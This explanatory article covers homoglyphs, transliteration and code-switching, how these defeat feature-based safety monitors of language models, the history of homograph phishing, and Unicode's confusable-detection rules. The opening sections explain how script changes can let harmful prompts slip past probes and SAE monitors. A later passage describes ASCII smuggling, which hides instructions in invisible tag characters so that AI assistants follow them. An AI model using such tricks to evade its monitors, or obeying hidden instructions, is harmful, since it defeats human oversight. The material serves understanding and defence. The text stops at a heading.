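# Homoglyphs, Script Switching and the Reliability of Feature-Based Safety Monitors

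## What are scripts, homoglyphs and feature-based monitors?

A homoglyph is a character that looks the same or nearly the same as a different character. The usual example is the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а, which look alike in most fonts although computers store them as unrelated numbers. The same message can also reach a computer in quite different forms without homoglyphs, because people write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence.

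Such variation is a problem for anything that checks text automatically, including the monitors that guard large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). Some monitors check the text itself, while feature-based monitors check the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. Either kind fails when it interprets a text differently from the model or person who acts on it. For example, a person who sees a familiar name in a web address goes by its appearance, but the browser uses the stored characters. A language model that can process Russian in Latin letters may answer a request written that way, even though its monitor scores the request as harmless noise.

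### Characters, glyphs and scripts

Unicode is the standard modern computers use to store text. It assigns each character a code point, a whole number written in hexadecimal after the prefix U+. Latin small a is U+0061 (97 in decimal), and Cyrillic small а is U+0430 (1,072 in decimal).

A glyph is the shape that appears on screen or paper. Under the design principles in the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard covers only character codes, and font makers decide on shapes. One character can therefore have several glyphs. For example, the Cyrillic letter п has different customary italic forms in Russia and Serbia. Two characters can also share a glyph, as Latin a and Cyrillic а do.

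A script is a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* notes that Russian and Ukrainian use different subsets of the Cyrillic script, so a script is broader than any one language's alphabet. A language can also use more than one script. The Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) gives the examples of Japanese, which uses four, counting a subset of Latin letters, and Turkish, which moved from Arabic script to Latin. It also gives several reasons why characters in different scripts look alike. Cyrillic is historically related to Greek and shares many letter forms with it, some alphabets have borrowed letters from another script, and simple shapes such as a line or a circle may have arisen independently many times. Unicode often encodes a borrowed letter a second time.

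Unicode gives Latin, Greek and Cyrillic letters separate code points even when they look the same. Whistler (2023), an editor of parts of the standard, lists the reasons. Readers of each script regard the other two as foreign writing, even though they recognize a few letters. Older computer encodings already kept the three apart, so a merged encoding could not have exchanged data with them reliably. Merging would also have made capitalization "an unholy mess". The capital shape B becomes b in Latin, β in Greek and в in Cyrillic, so software would have to work out the script from context before changing the case. One mobile-phone standard did merge Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes, to show Greek on devices with very small character sets, and it had to drop lowercase Greek. Keeping the scripts separate creates homoglyphs, but it was a sensible decision and Unicode is unlikely to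 reverse it.

In Unicode's security data, a confusable is a character or string that people easily mistake for another. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of the English word "scope", which looks just like a string made up entirely of Cyrillic letters. The document remarks that a machine can easily tell the two strings apart, but people can't do so by looking. Software can help them by reducing both strings to a common form before comparing them.

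### Four ways to change a text

Discussions of this subject often confuse four different operations. The Russian sentence "Это яйца Фаберже" ("These are Fabergé eggs") can undergo all four.

| Change | Result | Appearance | Sound | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph substitution | Это яйцa Фаберже | same | same | same | same |
| Transliteration | Eto yaytsa Faberzhe | different | roughly the same | same | same |
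| Code-switching | Это Fabergé eggs | partly different | partly different | partly different | same |
| Translation | These are Fabergé eggs | different | different | different | same |

In the first row, a Latin a replaces the Cyrillic а at the end of the second word. A Russian reader does not notice the change, but a program that searches the text for яйца no longer finds the word.

Transliteration writes the same words in another script, and romanization is transliteration into Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Transliteration Guidelines*, which describe the result of transliteration as only roughly phonetic, romanize the phrase about the eggs under three official systems as *yaytsa Faberzhe*, *jajca Faberže* and *âjca Faberže*. A monitor that handles one of these may not handle the others, or the spellings people improvise when they type. Serbian's two scripts, however,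 correspond so exactly that a program can convert Cyrillic to Latin and back without loss. Karne (2026) chose Serbian for *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* because this lets an experimenter change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning fixed.

Homoglyph substitution and transliteration both swap letters across scripts, which is probably why people confuse them. Homoglyph substitution preserves how a word looks, while transliteration roughly preserves how it sounds. For example, "scope" can be imitated entirely in Cyrillic letters, but a reader who took those letters at their Cyrillic values would pronounce the result something like "dzsore".

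*Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how language software handles code-switching, defines it as alternation between two or more languages within a single utterance or discourse. The script may change along with the language, as in the table, but it doesn't have to. "Eto Fabergé eggs" mixes the same two languages entirely in Latin letters. Code-switching is also a normal way to talk. Sheth and colleagues cite an estimate that about 43 percent of the world's people are bilingual and another 13 percent trilingual. A monitor that treated mixed language as suspicious in itself would flag many people who are just writing as they speak.

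Translation keeps only the meaning of a text. Of the four changes, it most alters how the text looks and sounds to people, but it may not be the largest change for a language model, which may have been trained on far more English than romanized Russian.

### Tokens and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are often parts of words. A program called a tokenizer produces them from the stored characters, not from the glyphs. Strings that were common in the data used to build the tokenizer tend to become one token or a few, while unusual strings break into more and smaller pieces. Replacing one Cyrillic а with a Latin a can therefore change how a whole word splits, even though the word looks the same on screen. Transliteration replaces nearly all the tokens.

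The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector using information from other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Activations in early layers depend heavily on the input tokens, while those in later layers can reflect what the passage is about. Two texts with no tokens in common may therefore still produce similar activations if the model has learned to represent their shared meaning. Whether a monitor still works after a change of script depends a good deal on how similar those activations are.

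### Three kinds of monitor

A text classifier takes the text of a prompt or reply and returns a harm score. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) names Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as examples. Such a classifier is normally a separate language model with its own tokenizer and training. Developers can use the same classifier with many chat models, but it has no access to what happens inside them.

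A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. Duan did this with up to 1,000 examples per task, taking the activation at the last token of the prompt. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds little delay and uses much less compute than running a second model. However, it works only with the model that produced its training data.

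Most such probes are linear. A linear probe computes the score

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number called the bias. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The monitor raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and the threshold be 0. A prompt with activation (0.9, 0.3) scores 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the alarm goes off. Suppose that the same prompt in another script has activation (0.5, 0.6). It scores 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1 and passes. The probe is exactly what it was; the activation has moved.

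The remaining kind of monitor relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each direction d is an SAE feature, the number f in front of it is how strongly the feature fires, and c is a constant. In the autoencoders that Karne used, m is 16,384 and roughly 10 to 20 features fire at a time. A feature in these autoencoders stays at exactly zero until its input passes a threshold fixed during training, so a somewhat weaker input can switch it off completely.

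SAE training uses no list of concepts, so somebody has to find out afterwards what each feature responds to. Because there are far too many features to inspect by hand, the usual solution is to give a language model the texts on which a feature fired most strongly and have it write a short description, the feature label. An auditor could then search for a label such as "deception" and raise an alarm whenever that feature fires. Karne describes this kind of use and questions it. The label may name the right concept but omit the range of languages and scripts in which the feature tracks it, and in Serbian that range was often narrower than the label implied.

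The two feature-based methods go wrong for different reasons. With a probe, a developer starts from a concept and uses training examples to find a matching direction, so the weak point is the choice of examples. An SAE finds the directions first, and each one is labelled later based on a handful of texts. If those texts were all in English, the label is untested in other languages.

### Measuring a monitor

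This research often uses two measures. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR) is the share of harmful texts caught when the threshold flags 1% of harmless ones. Some papers call the true positive rate recall.

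Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless messages and 4 harmful ones. One harmless message scores 0.95, nine score between 0.7 and 0.8, and ninety score below 0.3. The harmful messages score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. There are 400 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message at 0.9 scores higher than 99 of the harmless ones, and the other three each score higher than 90, for a total of 369 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 369/400, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.85, the monitor flags one of the 100 harmless messages and one of the 4 harmful ones, so its TPR at 1% FPR is 25 percent.

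A monitor can thus have a respectable AUROC and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. Recall at a 1 percent false positive rate is closer to practice, because nearly all traffic is harmless. On a million harmless messages a day, even that rate means 10,000 false alarms. The gap between the two measures also appears in real data. When Duan updated models without changing their harmfulness probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, while recall at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

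### Three kinds of failure

When a feature-based monitor misses a harmful text in an unfamiliar script, the cause may be the model, the monitor or the threshold.

The model may not represent the content at all. If it cannot understand romanized Russian, its activations will not reflect whether a request written that way is harmful, and no probe can tell the difference by content. Partial failures of this kind are common enough. According to Sheth and colleagues, multilingual models do worse on code-switched text than on text in one language, mainly because their training data contain too little of it. A model that cannot understand a request can hardly carry it out, so missing it does little damage. But if the model passes the text on to a person who reads Russian, the harmful content still reaches them.

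A more worrying possibility is that the model represents the content, and can act on it, but the monitor doesn't detect it. Researchers can test for this by training a fresh probe on activations from the altered texts. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the information was there. Duan ran the equivalent test for model updates and found that retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, because the distinction between harmful and harmless had survived but its direction had shifted. Since that experiment changed the model rather than the texts, it shows that a frozen probe can miss a signal that is still present, but not how often a new script has that effect. A fresh probe also shows only that the distinction can be recovered from the activations, not that the model uses it.

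Finally, the monitor may rank texts correctly but apply the wrong threshold. Suppose that all 104 messages in the example above arrive in another script and every score drops by 0.3. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the highest harmful score is now 0.6, so the monitor catches nothing at the old threshold of 0.85. If the scores rose instead, the monitor would flag many ordinary messages. TPR at 1% FPR can also hide this problem, because recomputing it on the altered texts sets a new threshold and gives 25 percent again. The failure shows up only when the monitor is tested at the threshold in use.

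A wrong threshold needs resetting with some examples in the new script, a probe that can't detect the content in that script needs different training data, and a model that does not represent the text's meaning needs more training. The last problem is easier to rule out than to confirm, because a newly trained probe can fail even when the model does represent the meaning. The probe may have used the wrong layer or token, or the meaning may be encoded in a form that no linear probe can extract.

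## How have look-alike characters been used in phishing?

In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank or a well-known company, usually to collect passwords or money. In a homograph attack, the attacker uses look-alike characters to register a domain name (the "example.com" part of a web address) that looks like somebody else's. Since 2001, researchers have repeatedly shown how well this can work, but they have found few criminals doing it.

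### The first look-alike domain

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described the problem in *The Homograph Attack*, published in February 2002. Their paper opens with a stock-market hoax from April 1999 (which it misdates to 2000). Somebody created a fake Bloomberg news page reporting that another company was about to buy PairGain Technologies for roughly twice its market value, and posted a link to it on a message board for investors. PairGain's share price jumped 31 percent and then fell sharply. The link contained only a numerical address, which might have warned a careful reader. The address bl00mberg.com, which has zeros for the letter o and which somebody had already registered, would have been more convincing, but it is still easy to spot.

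Internet standards bodies were then preparing to allow domain names in other alphabets. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher thought this was worthwhile. They cited a forecast that English speakers would make up only 37 percent of Internet users by the end of 2002, and a Russian news site would naturally prefer газета.ру to gazeta.ru. But the Russian letters а, е, р and у look just like English ones. The designers had already excluded many confusing symbols, such as variants of the hyphen, but they could hardly exclude ordinary Russian letters.

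With such letters, a fake Bloomberg address could look identical to the real one. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher also imagined an attacker who imitates a bank's address and silently relays all traffic to the real bank. Customers would see their own accounts as usual, so the attacker could collect passwords for years, especially from people who had bookmarked the fake address. Knowing the correct spelling would not protect customers, because people click on most addresses instead of typing them.

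To show that the attack could work, the two students registered a version of microsoft.com containing the Russian letters с and о. At the time, most browsers needed an extra program to open such a name, and some displayed it as gibberish.

The simplest defense they suggested was to ban names that mix alphabets, but they thought this would block useful names such as CNNenEspañol.com. A check for mixed scripts would in fact accept that name, because Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter. They also suggested that browsers could color all foreign letters, or highlight only words that mix alphabets. A browser could also use a table of identical letters to check whether the requested name resembled another registered name, and warn the user if it did. Browsers later adopted variations on the last two ideas.

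### How domain names store other scripts

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that computers use to find the numerical address behind a name. It originally accepted only English letters, digits and hyphens, which all belong to ASCII, a set of 128 characters from the 1960s. Many other network programs were also written for ASCII names. An internationalized domain name (IDN) can contain characters from many scripts, so it has to be converted to ASCII before the existing directory can handle it. Chromium is the open-source browser project that underlies Chrome and Edge. According to its *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, the browser does this conversion before looking up the name.

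The encoding is called Punycode. It turns the German word bücher ("books") into xn--bcher-kva. The prefix xn-- marks an encoded name, bcher is what remains of the word without its one non-ASCII letter, and kva stands for a number that identifies both the missing letter and its place. The letter ü has code point 252, which is 124 more than 128, the first number outside ASCII. A letter can go into bcher at six places, numbered 0 to 5, and ü belongs at place 1. The number is therefore

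124 × 6 + 1 = 745

and Punycode writes 745 as kva. To decode the name, a program divides 745 by 6. The quotient, 124, gives the letter ü, and the remainder, 1, gives its place.

Because the conversion is exact, look-alike names remain distinct in the DNS. Readers can confuse them only when a browser converts a name back into its original script for display. A browser that always showed Punycode would expose most imitations but make legitimate names unreadable. For example, the Chinese name 短.co ("short") would appear as xn--s7y.co, and a Chinese reader could not easily tell whether that was the right site. Browsers therefore have to choose which form to show for each name.

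### The browser disclosures of 2005 and 2017

The attack became practical once browsers supported IDNs. In February 2005, Eric Johanson demonstrated it at the hacker conference ShmooCon with an imitation of paypal.com in which the first a was Cyrillic. The next month, the CERT Coordination Center's advisory *Multiple web browsers vulnerable to spoofing via Internationalized Domain Name support* (2005) listed Apple, KDE, Mozilla, Opera and Red Hat among the affected vendors. It also listed a VeriSign plug-in that added IDN support to Internet Explorer, which had none built in. Mozilla responded by making Firefox 1.0.1 display IDNs in Punycode, which also made legitimate IDNs harder to read.

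By 2017 the main browsers generally displayed an IDN in its own script unless it mixed scripts, in which case they showed Punycode. An imitation of apple.com with one Cyrillic letter would therefore appear as xn--pple-43d.com. *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) described a name that passed this test because every letter in it was Cyrillic. Zheng had registered xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed in a form that looked like apple.com. He told Fortune (2017) that in many cases the browsers' font made the two names "visually indistinguishable".

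Zheng reported the problem to the makers of Chrome and Firefox on January 20, 2017. Chrome's developers had a fix by March 24, and it was reaching users in Chrome 58 when Zheng published his account in April. Firefox's developers declined to make a similar change, arguing that imitations written entirely in one script "can't be detected programmatically" and that registries should prevent them. In domains without such protection, including .com, they left brand owners to register the look-alikes themselves.

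They had a point, because the Russian word сор ("litter") looks like the English word "cop", and the letters alone don't show whether a domain's owner wants to deceive anyone. But a browser can still compare a name with a list of well-known sites, much as Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had suggested, though this protects only the sites on the list.

The padlock that browsers displayed beside secure addresses didn't help users spot imitations either. iTnews' *Unicode flaw in Chrome and Firefox aids phishing* reports that the security company Wordfence registered an imitation of epic.com and obtained a free certificate for it, so the browsers marked the connection as secure. The certificate was valid because Wordfence owned the domain it named. Zheng recommended a password manager, a program that fills in saved passwords. It matches the stored characters of a domain, so it won't offer the password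 for apple.com to a site that only looks like apple.com.

A year later, the protection still varied between browsers. Krebs on Security (2018) challenged readers with a link to a Cyrillic imitation of ca.com, the address of the software firm CA Technologies, and warned that spotting it might depend on their browser. For *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names* (2018), Liu, Lu and colleagues tested ten widely used browsers on computers and phones. Five of the desktop versions and one Android version were still vulnerable. Several mobile browsers had a worse fault, because they showed an IDN page's title in the address bar instead of its address. Attackers can give a page any title, so they would not need a look-alike name.

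### How common are look-alike domains?

Researchers carried out all these demonstrations. To find out what other people were doing, Holgers, Watson and Gribble, in *Cutting through the Confusion* (2006), recorded nine days of web requests from 828 network addresses, roughly one per computer, in the University of Washington's computer science department. They took the names of the sites visited and of the 500 most popular websites, replaced up to three characters in each name with others from Unicode's list of confusables, and checked which of the resulting names somebody had registered.

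They found 237 registered look-alikes of the sites in the department's traffic and 162 of the popular sites. About 45 percent of the look-alikes displayed advertisements, 21 percent had no content and 13 percent were for sale. Only 1.3 percent copied the real site, and those copies were parodies or warnings about this kind of attack. None of the 828 computers visited an impostor. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if the department were a random sample of the public, zero in 828 would be compatible with up to 0.4 percent of computers visiting one in a nine-day period. Computer scientists may also be harder to fool than most people.

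Liu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, scanning the complete lists of names under .com, .net, .org and 53 endings in other scripts in September and October 2017. Of about 154.6 million names, 1,472,836, or just under 1 percent, were IDNs. They drew each IDN as an image and compared it with images of the 1,000 most popular domain names, using a standard similarity measure on which 1 means identical. They set the threshold at 0.95 after judging some examples by eye. This produced 1,516 look-alikes, 91 of which appeared identical to the real name. Roughly one in 1,000 IDNs, or one in 100,000 of all the names scanned, was a look-alike of a popular site.

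Three blacklists of malicious sites contained 6,241 of the IDNs, but most of these were not look-alikes. More than half were in Chinese, and many advertised online gambling, which is illegal in China, without imitating any brand. Only 100 of the 1,516 look-alikes were on a blacklist, and brand owners had registered at least 73 of the 1,516 for their own protection. When the researchers examined 100 look-alikes by hand, most were unreachable, for sale, parked (earning money from advertisements) or test pages. They confirmed one phishing case, an imitation of the Chinese payment service Alipay.

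A survey like this can miss phishing sites, which often stay up only briefly. For example, *Real-time Detection of Internationalized Brand Abuse And Other IDN-Based Misconduct* (Schiffman, 2018) reports a look-alike of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, found in March or April 2018. But attackers were leaving many possible look-alikes unused. Liu and colleagues generated 42,671 convincing look-alikes of the 1,000 popular names by changing a single character, and people had registered only 237 of them. The registrar GoDaddy approved all ten that the researchers tried to register.

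Barnett (2023) found about 1.3 million IDNs under general-purpose endings such as .com, 388 of which resembled the main website names of the ten most valuable global brands. In 2026 Have I Been Squatted, a service that watches for look-alike domains, searched .com for IDNs that resemble any ordinary ASCII name. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the service found 161,894 pairs of IDNs and matching ASCII names, and adds that resemblance alone does not show bad intent.

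| Study | Published | Look-alikes of | IDN look-alikes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holgers and colleagues | 2006 | 500 most popular websites | 24 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2018 | 1,000 most popular domain names | 1,516 |
| Barnett | 2023 | Ten most valuable brands | 388 |
| Have I Been Squatted, reported by Antipov | 2026 | Any ASCII name in .com | 161,894 pairs |

The counts do not form a trend, since each study looked for imitations of a different set of names. The last figure is by far the largest, mainly because it covers every ASCII name in .com, including small businesses and unused domains. The ten most imitated sites in the 2017 data had 514 look-alikes in total, and Barnett's ten brands had 388 six years later. This is the closest comparison over time, and although the lists and methods differ, it shows no sign of rapid growth.

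Ordinary ASCII look-alikes, such as a capital I in place of the small l in "paypal" or rn in place of m, seem to be much more common. Holgers and colleagues found that 85 percent of the look-alikes of popular sites, and 88 percent of those in the university's traffic, used only Latin characters. More recently, IT-Online reported that people had registered 2,395 of 23,123 possible variants of google.com, counting variants of all kinds. Liu and colleagues had found 121 IDN look-alikes of google.com in 2017. These two counts used methods too different to give an exact ratio, but they are consistent with the older finding that most look-alikes use only Latin characters.

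This is probably because simpler tricks work well enough. A check for mixed scripts can't catch a name made entirely of ASCII letters. Many phishers don't even need a look-alike domain. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* reports that nearly a third of 29,300 phishing indicators were associated with hosting platforms, where customers can publish pages under the platform's own domain. A low count of IDN look-alikes is therefore weak evidence of how many people would fall for one.

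### Two characters that passed Chromium's checks

In October 2026, researchers at Have I Been Squatted announced that two characters could get look-alike names past Chromium's defenses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Two Characters Can Bypass Chromium's Phishing Defenses, Researchers Find*. The researchers had registered 20 demonstration domains that resembled the addresses of Apple, SpaceX, Okta, Nike and other brands. According to Antipov, Chrome and Edge displayed them almost like the real addresses instead of switching to Punycode, and the problem was still present in Chrome 154 at the time of the research.

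The names had passed two checks. One looks for suspicious combinations of characters, and the other reduces a name to a simplified form and compares it with nearly 8,500 popular sites. Chromium can also warn users as they open a suspicious site, but those warnings did not cover every case. Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable* calls Chromium's rules the most advanced of their kind and notes that the imitation of apple.com was not identical to the real name. An attentive reader therefore had some chance of noticing it, but almost no chance of noticing Zheng's version in 2017.

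Email programs also differed. Gmail displayed all 20 domains in their deceptive form when they appeared in senders' addresses, while Outlook on the web showed Punycode. The researchers did not test spam filters, sender reputation or link scanning, so their result does not show that a phishing email from such an address would reach an inbox.

Antipov reports no response from Google or Microsoft. The researchers did not confirm any large-scale criminal use of the gap, and their own 20 domains led to harmless pages. One defense they recommended, the passkey, works even if nobody notices the difference. A passkey is a cryptographic replacement for a password that works only with the domain for which the user created it, so a look-alike domain cannot use it.

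### Invisible characters in email

A look-alike domain deceives a person but not the computer, which has the correct characters. A phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in September instead deceived an email filter. Readers saw ordinary words, but the filter received different text.

The senders used Unicode's tag characters, which are invisible copies of the ASCII characters. Tag characters were originally used to mark the language of a text, but their use for hiding text was already well known in AI security as ASCII smuggling. An attacker can use them to hide instructions from human readers in a web page or an email, but an AI assistant may still process and follow them. This is a form of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system handles.

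Microsoft's researchers were looking for such hidden instructions. Their first detection rule flagged every message with a tag character, which caused false alarms on the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because Unicode builds them from tag characters. After the researchers excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless until the number of matches rose suddenly in February 2026. In a sample of the new messages, the researchers found that senders had put an invisible character inside financial words such as "funding", but they found no hidden instructions. A filter that searches for the exact word would miss the altered version. A machine-learning filter might also be affected, since the extra character can change the word's tokens.

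The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first few weeks, weekday totals ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, peaking on February 26, and weekend totals fell almost to zero. Weekday volume had dropped by roughly 80 percent by late March, and the campaign's high-volume phase ended after May 15. The messages offered business loans and credit, and came from hundreds of disposable domains whose names combined a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding".

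Even so, Microsoft's email protection flagged over 99 percent of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Its other checks included the reputation of senders and links, and it could also extract the text from an image of a message, which leaves out anything invisible. If the same rate held on the peak day, these checks missed fewer than about 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages. Microsoft sells this protection, and its figure does not measure how other companies' filters performed or how many messages a simple keyword filter would have missed.

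The invisible characters could even make the messages easier to catch. They are so rare in ordinary email that a filter that makes an exception for the flags can treat them as strong evidence of manipulation. The messages were sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, and may have benefited from its reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that, in tests, its own moderation system gave the same verdicts to messages with and without the characters.

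The emails were part of a longer operation that the security company Fortra had described in September 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). It used AI-generated emails to target applicants for US Small Business Administration loans. Microsoft found that the operation began before the senders used the invisible characters and continued after they stopped, so the characters were evidently not essential.

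## How do the Unicode standard, browsers and registries catch look-alike names?

A registry, the organization that runs a domain ending such as .com, decides which names people may register, and browsers control how those names are displayed. Both use rules and data from the Unicode Consortium. The Consortium also defines normalization, a more basic tool that doesn't deal with most look-alikes, although people often expect it to.

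### Normalization

Unicode often provides more than one way to store the same text. The letter é can be stored as the single code point U+00E9, or as a plain e followed by U+0301, a combining accent that attaches to the letter before it. A program that compares stored characters would treat "café" stored in these two ways as two different words. Normalization converts both to the same form.

The Unicode Consortium defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings are the same text stored in different ways, like the two versions of é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links a variant character to its plainer form. The Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2018) lists examples such as ① and 1, ¼ and 1/4, and the narrow and ordinary forms of the Japanese character カ.

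Unicode has four normalization forms because a program can either keep or remove compatibility variants, and can store an accented letter either whole or as a base letter plus a separate accent. The K in NFKC and NFKD stands for compatibility.

| Form | é becomes | Full-width ａ becomes | Cyrillic а becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | é (one code point) | ａ | а |
| NFD | e + accent | ａ | а |
| NFKC | é (one code point) | a | а |
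| NFKD | e + accent | a | а |

Full-width letters come from East Asian encodings in which a Latin letter could be as wide as a Chinese character. Unicode's data list ａ as a wide version of a, so NFKC replaces it with a. Cyrillic а has no such entry because it belongs to another alphabet, and normalization depends on a character's identity rather than its appearance. Whistler notes that normalization leaves most characters unchanged. Every letter in Zheng's 2017 imitation of apple.com also comes through unchanged.

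NFKC can also remove distinctions that affect meaning. For example, it turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The Consortium warns that mathematical notation relies on some of these distinctions, so a program that needs to preserve meaning should normally use NFC.

### Skeletons

The Consortium deals with appearance in a separate document, Unicode Technical Standard 39 (UTS 39). It covers identifiers, strings such as domain names and user names that each refer to one particular thing. Version 18.0.0 came out on August 27, 2026.

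Under UTS 39, every character is either Allowed or Restricted in identifiers. The Restricted characters include obsolete letters, technical symbols and most invisible characters. If C is the set of characters that a system's own syntax permits, the safer set is

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exceptions

The system keeps only its characters that are also Allowed, then adds back any it needs, such as $ in some programming languages.

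This still leaves Latin a and Cyrillic а, since both are everyday letters. To detect such pairs, a program computes a skeleton for each string. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table that assigns each group of look-alikes a prototype, a character or short sequence that represents the whole group. For text that runs from left to right, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
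2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. One of the standard's examples is the word "Circle" and its all-Cyrillic imitation "СігсӀе". NFD changes neither string, and neither has invisible characters to delete. The third step replaces the six Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters C, i, r, c, l and e. It leaves the real word unchanged because its letters are their own prototypes. The last step changes nothing, so both skeletons are "Circle" and the strings are confusable.

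Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so the order of characters on screen can differ from the order in storage. Checking them takes an extra first step, in which a program arranges the characters as a reader would see them. Two strings that mix Latin and Hebrew may look the same in an English paragraph but different in a Hebrew one, so the full test depends on the direction of the surrounding text.

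The table comes partly from programs that searched fonts for identical shapes and partly from lists by volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The Consortium removed pairs that always looked different at common sizes. It also made the relation transitive, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X and Z count as confusable too. Transitivity makes the test fast, because a program can look up each character once instead of comparing every pair. But it also produces some odd matches, such as the dotless ı of Turkish with an ordinary i, because the two look the same under an accent.

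The table also misses some cases. Two spellings of the Tamil word "shri" start with different letters but look identical on some very common platforms. The table misses this pair because it can match a single character with another character or with a sequence, but not one sequence with another.

A skeleton is useful only for comparing strings. The Unicode Consortium says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". For example, the prototype of m is the pair rn, so the skeleton of "modern" is "rnodern". Programs should not display skeletons to users, and they have to recompute any stored skeletons when they update to a new version of Unicode, because the mappings can change.

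Skeletons can also conflict with NFKC. The blogger paultendo found 31 such conflicts in a table of about 6,565 mappings, as described in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC turns ſ, the long s of old English printing, into s because it is a form of that letter, but its prototype is f because it looks like an f. A developer who runs NFKC before computing skeletons will therefore miss the resemblance to f.

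### Script sets and restriction levels

A skeleton is useful only if there is another name to compare it with. Checking for mixed scripts requires just the name itself.

Each character has a set of scripts in which people use it. For the letter r, the set is just Latin, and for most Chinese characters it includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean writing. Digits and common punctuation belong to every script. A program intersects these sets to find the scripts that all the characters in a string share. If they share none, the string is mixed-script.

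| String | Contents | Scripts left | Mixed-script? | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin letters | Latin | no | Circle |
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic letters | Cyrillic | no | Circle |
| Сirсlе | both | none | yes | Circle |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and the digit 1 | Latin | no | Circle |

The script test catches only one of the three imitations. Skeletons catch all three, provided that the program has the real name for comparison.

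Ordinary Japanese text would fail a simple version of the test, because it combines Chinese characters with two syllabaries, hiragana and katakana. UTS 39 therefore adds a combined "Japanese" entry to the script set of each character that Japanese uses. In the string ねガ, the hiragana sign has the set {Hiragana, Japanese} and the katakana sign has {Katakana, Japanese}. The intersection is {Japanese}, so the string counts as single-script.

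Digits need a separate test. A Bengali name could contain both an ordinary 8 and the similar-looking Bengali digit four, ৪. Within each number system the digits have consecutive code points, so subtracting a digit's value from its code point gives the code point of that system's zero. For the Bengali four this is U+09EA − 4 = U+09E6, and for the ordinary 8 it is U+0038 − 8 = U+0030. The zeros differ, so the name mixes number systems.

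UTS 39 defines six restriction levels, so developers can choose how much script mixing to accept. Each level also allows everything that the levels above it in this table allow.

| Level | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Only the 128 ASCII characters |
| 2. Single Script | Any string that passes the mixed-script test |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin together with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing |
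| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of Allowed characters, such as Teχ or Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Any characters |

The levels measure how much a name mixes scripts, so a deceptive name can still meet a strict level. "Circ1e" is at level 1, the strictest, because it is pure ASCII. "СігсӀе" is at level 2 if the system permits all its letters. The half-Cyrillic "Сirсlе" is at level 5 because Cyrillic is one of the two exceptions at level 4.

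### Names wholly in one script

UTS 39 calls two strings whole-script confusables if they look alike but each is written entirely in a different script, such as "Circle" in Latin and "СігсӀе" in Cyrillic. A program can check whether a name has any such counterpart, but the Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings, such as the English word "circle", because the two scripts share so many shapes.

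A domain's ending helps show which script to expect in the name. The Consortium considers the Latin word appropriate in circle.com and the Cyrillic string appropriate under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic ending, so a browser might warn the user if the two were swapped. However, a legitimate name can use a different script from its ending, as when a Russian company uses its Cyrillic name under .com. Browser makers had to decide how many such names they were willing to make unreadable.

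### How Chrome and Firefox choose what to display

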